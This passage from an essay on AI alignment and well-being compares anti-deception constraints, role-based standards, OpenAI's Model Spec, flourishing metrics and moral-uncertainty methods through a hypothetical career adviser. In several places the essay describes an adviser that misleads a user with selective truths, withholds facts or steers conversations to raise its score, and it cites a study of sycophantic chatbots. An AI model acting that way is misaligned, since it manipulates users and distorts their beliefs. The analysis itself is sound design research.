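A designer could instead keep maximising life satisfaction and add a rule against deceiving people. The adviser could no longer tell Ana that there are no better jobs, but it could say nothing. With her original ratings, it would stay silent because that gives the higher total. If she asked directly, it would have to answer truthfully or decline, so it would have a reason to keep the conversation away from careers.

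If the rule forbids only false statements, the adviser could also mislead her with true ones. It could mention that people at the laboratory come home tired and leave out that the laboratory would hire her. A better rule has to cover the beliefs the adviser's words produce.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a rule of this kind. They model a person's preferences and beliefs as things that change while she uses an AI system. The system tries to improve her well-being, but only within limits on how it may change her. One limit, which they call epistemic integrity, applies to every belief *b* that influences her preferences:

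E[error(*b*ₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(*b*ₜ).

In words, the belief's expected error at the next step must not exceed its current error. For forecasts, Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring error with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability a person gives and what happens. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the laboratory would hire her, when it certainly would. Her error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The rule forbids a lie that would convince her she had no chance, because her error would rise to 1. It allows telling her the truth, which would reduce the error to 0, and saying nothing, which would leave it at 0.64.

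So a rule against causing error does not by itself require anyone to correct it. Kanwal and Tran write that a system "may also help reduce" errors where there is reliable evidence, but whether it does depends on its target. Their target covers both objective flourishing and preference satisfaction, and would probably favour telling Ana. A system that maximised her life satisfaction under the same rule would leave her in the records office.

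Taken literally, the formula also permits some lies. If Ana is already certain that nobody else would hire her, her error is 1 and cannot rise, so the adviser could tell her that she is right. A designer would still need a separate ban on lying.

The formula also covers errors that the system did nothing to cause. Suppose the laboratory opens a year after Ana meets the adviser. Her true belief that no better job exists becomes false, so its error rises and the adviser has to tell her. If the laboratory had opened the day before they met, the adviser could have kept quiet for ten years. Kanwal and Tran explain the rule as a requirement not to make errors worse, which avoids this result because the adviser did not cause the error in either case.

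Another of their limits could prevent a system from correcting Ana. It caps how far the system may move a person's preferences from where a baseline policy would have left them. Suppose that preferring the laboratory to the records office counts as a distance of 1 in each of the ten years, and that the cap is 5. If the baseline is to do nothing, telling Ana produces a total distance of 10, which exceeds the cap. If the baseline is instead a human careers adviser who would have told her, staying silent also exceeds the cap.

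Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the cap and the measure of distance open. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison in education, and they accept that doing nothing is a poor baseline when a person's existing path reflects discrimination or addiction. In earlier research, they found that students' preferences about education rested partly on mistaken folk theories and changed when those mistakes were corrected. A designer could exempt such changes from the cap, on the grounds that Ana always wanted interesting work and has only changed her mind about where to find it.

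A designer needs a stronger rule to make the adviser speak up. Requiring it to reduce every error would force it to tell the man about his untreatable illness. A duty to disclose facts that bear on a decision the person can still make would apply to Ana but not to him. But the adviser would have to judge which decisions each person can still make, and it would sometimes be wrong.

### Standards for a role

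Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that depend on an AI system's role and that people with different interests should be able to agree to. They describe a good assistant as one that does not assume it knows what a user wants. It helps the user make an informed choice when the choice is hard, without deciding for them. It gives the user's values more weight than their passing requests, lets those values change without manipulating them, and respects other people.

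The implications for Ana depend on which system she is using. A careers adviser should tell her about the laboratory, because finding openings is its job. The software that pays her salary should not look for other employers. A general assistant falls between the two, and should at least mention the laboratory if Ana says she would like a change.

Suppose the hospital provides the assistant. The hospital could reasonably object to paying for a tool that recruits its staff for other employers, and Ana to one that lies to her about other jobs. They might agree that the assistant will not advertise vacancies elsewhere but will answer honestly if she asks. This compromise is fair, but Ana never asks, because she thinks she knows the answer.

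Standards for a role could easily turn back into scores. Suppose engineers give an assistant a separate score for each kind of task, and it earns 9 for helping Ana with recipes but only 4 for careers advice. If it maximises its total, it has a reason to steer her towards cooking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that prefer doing a given task well to doing it badly, but have no preference between one series of tasks and another, so they would gain nothing by changing the subject. They say it remains unclear how to build such a system at scale.

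They also point out that developers already do something like this. The people who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful. Those are standards for an assistant, and they depend little on what the raters themselves want.

The main drawback is that standards give little guidance about quantities. They can forbid a charity to take bribes or ignore an application, but the charity cannot use them to choose between funding Joseph's pump, Victor's therapy and Lucia's opera without a measure of how much each person would benefit.

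### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is close to this approach. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models are instead supposed to follow a chain of command, in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users have different levels of authority. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without making the user justify the business first.

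OpenAI defends this on grounds of autonomy and intellectual freedom. It argues that if its models followed only instructions they judged good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for all their users. It adds that greater intelligence would not solve the problem, because intelligence alone does not determine how to trade values off against each other.

The guidelines make truthfulness a default that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". When it introduced a version of the Model Spec in 2025, OpenAI said models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda.

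In its 2026 explanation, OpenAI does not say what makes time beneficial or name a theory of well-being. Following users' instructions comes closest to satisfying their preferences, and being truthful by default tends to make those preferences better informed. But OpenAI argues for deferring to users on the grounds that they are entitled to decide, which does not imply that getting what they want makes them better off. A hedonist could accept the same rules. OpenAI also says that the Model Spec describes the behaviour it is aiming for, and that its models do not yet fully follow it.

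### Flourishing in several dimensions

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose judging AI systems by six kinds of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They combine these into a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1, and divide the change in the sum by the resources spent to get a "return on flourishing".

One reason to track several dimensions is that people can like a product that is harming them without realising it is the cause. Ruan and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which people used more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those who used the more sycophantic ones became less satisfied with their face-to-face contact with people and were more likely to return to the chatbot, which a company that counted only return visits would have recorded as a success.

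The weights matter as much here as they did for capabilities. Suppose telling Ana lowers her emotional well-being from 8 to 7 and raises her spiritual well-being, which includes meaning and purpose, from 5 to 7. If each weight is 1/6, the weighted sum rises by about 0.17. If emotional well-being has a weight of 0.4 and spiritual well-being 0.1, the sum falls by 0.2. Ruan and colleagues say that nobody has yet calibrated the weights.

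They therefore don't let the sum decide alone. An organisation should normally go ahead with an AI project only if it meets five conditions:

1. Flourishing as a whole is higher than it would have been without the project.
2. No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
3. No group that the project substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under other weights, measures, time horizons and assumptions about what caused it.
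5. No feasible alternative design does better.

In their invented example, a company uses AI to raise output by 15 per cent and cut errors by 12 per cent, but its workers lose autonomy, security and a sense of meaning. The project fails, however large the gains, and the company has to redesign it.

These conditions protect people better from harmful projects than from harmful neglect. Telling Ana would fail the fourth condition, because whether the result is positive or negative depends on the weights. Leaving her alone is not a project, so it needs no approval, even if her sense of purpose is already below the threshold. A designer who wanted to help people like Ana would have to apply the same tests to doing nothing.

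Ruan and colleagues are also unclear about how far machines should maximise flourishing. They write down an objective for AI systems that adds flourishing to profit or efficiency, and they expect flourishing to dominate it as goods become abundant. But they say that their measure is not a ready-made reward function, and that maximising it must not override people's rights. The second position is easier to defend while the weights are guesses. It also fits well with standards for a role, since an outside body could measure an assistant's effect on its users in all six dimensions while the assistant just tries to be a good assistant.

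Laukkonen and colleagues would let users decide what flourishing means. They distinguish guidance that a person has agreed to from goals that experts impose on her. Some people may choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, and others one that holds them to their long-term aims. Ana might well choose the first kind because she believes there is no better career for an assistant to guide her towards, and her consent would then rest on the same mistake as her choice of job.

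### Weighing the theories by credence

A designer who cannot decide which theory is true could weight each theory by how likely it seems. William MacAskill and other philosophers have developed this approach for uncertainty about morality in general. Suppose the designer has 60 per cent credence in a life satisfaction theory and 40 per cent in a capability theory. Suppose also that telling Ana lowers her life satisfaction by 10 points over the ten years and opens two more careers to her.

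To combine these, the designer needs an exchange rate. If one career is worth 5 points, the expected value of telling her is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2, and the adviser should say nothing. If one career is worth 10 points, the expected value is −6 + 8 = 2, and the adviser should tell her. The facts and credences are the same in both cases. The rate can't be derived from either theory, because neither assigns intrinsic value to what the other counts.

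One way to avoid choosing a rate is to score the options from 0 to 1 under each theory, as some do with different people's preferences. With only two options, silence then scores 0.6 and telling scores 0.4. But suppose the adviser could also spread a false rumour that Ana is about to lose her job, which would make her miserable and open no new careers.

| Option | Life satisfaction (rescaled) | Careers (rescaled) | Weighted score |
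|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 80 (1) | 1 (0) | 0.60 |
| Tell Ana about the laboratory | 70 (0.8) | 3 (1) | 0.88 |
| Spread the rumour | 30 (0) | 1 (0) | 0 |

Telling Ana now ranks first. Nobody would choose to spread the rumour, but including it as an option widens the scale for life satisfaction, so a loss of 10 points counts for less. A designer could therefore change the adviser's behaviour just by adding options it will never choose.

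Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have studied a different method, in which imagined delegates, one for each theory, bargain with each other. Each delegate wants as much as possible of whatever their theory values. They only have to judge whether a proposed deal is better than what will happen if they fail to agree, so they never have to compare points with careers.

Suppose that if the delegates fail to agree, a lottery gives the life satisfaction delegate a 60 per cent chance of deciding and the capability delegate a 40 per cent chance. The first would choose silence and the second would choose telling, so the expected result is 76 points and 1.8 careers. If the adviser could instead tell Ana about the laboratory and help her through her first year there, she would have 77 points and three careers. Both delegates would do better than they could expect from the lottery, so both can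 accept this option. That would still be true if life satisfaction were scored out of 100 instead of 10.

The result depends instead on what happens when the delegates disagree. If the adviser then says nothing, the life satisfaction delegate gets 80 points without a deal, so it will refuse any deal that involves telling Ana. This default would give one theory a veto, even though doing nothing can look neutral for a machine.
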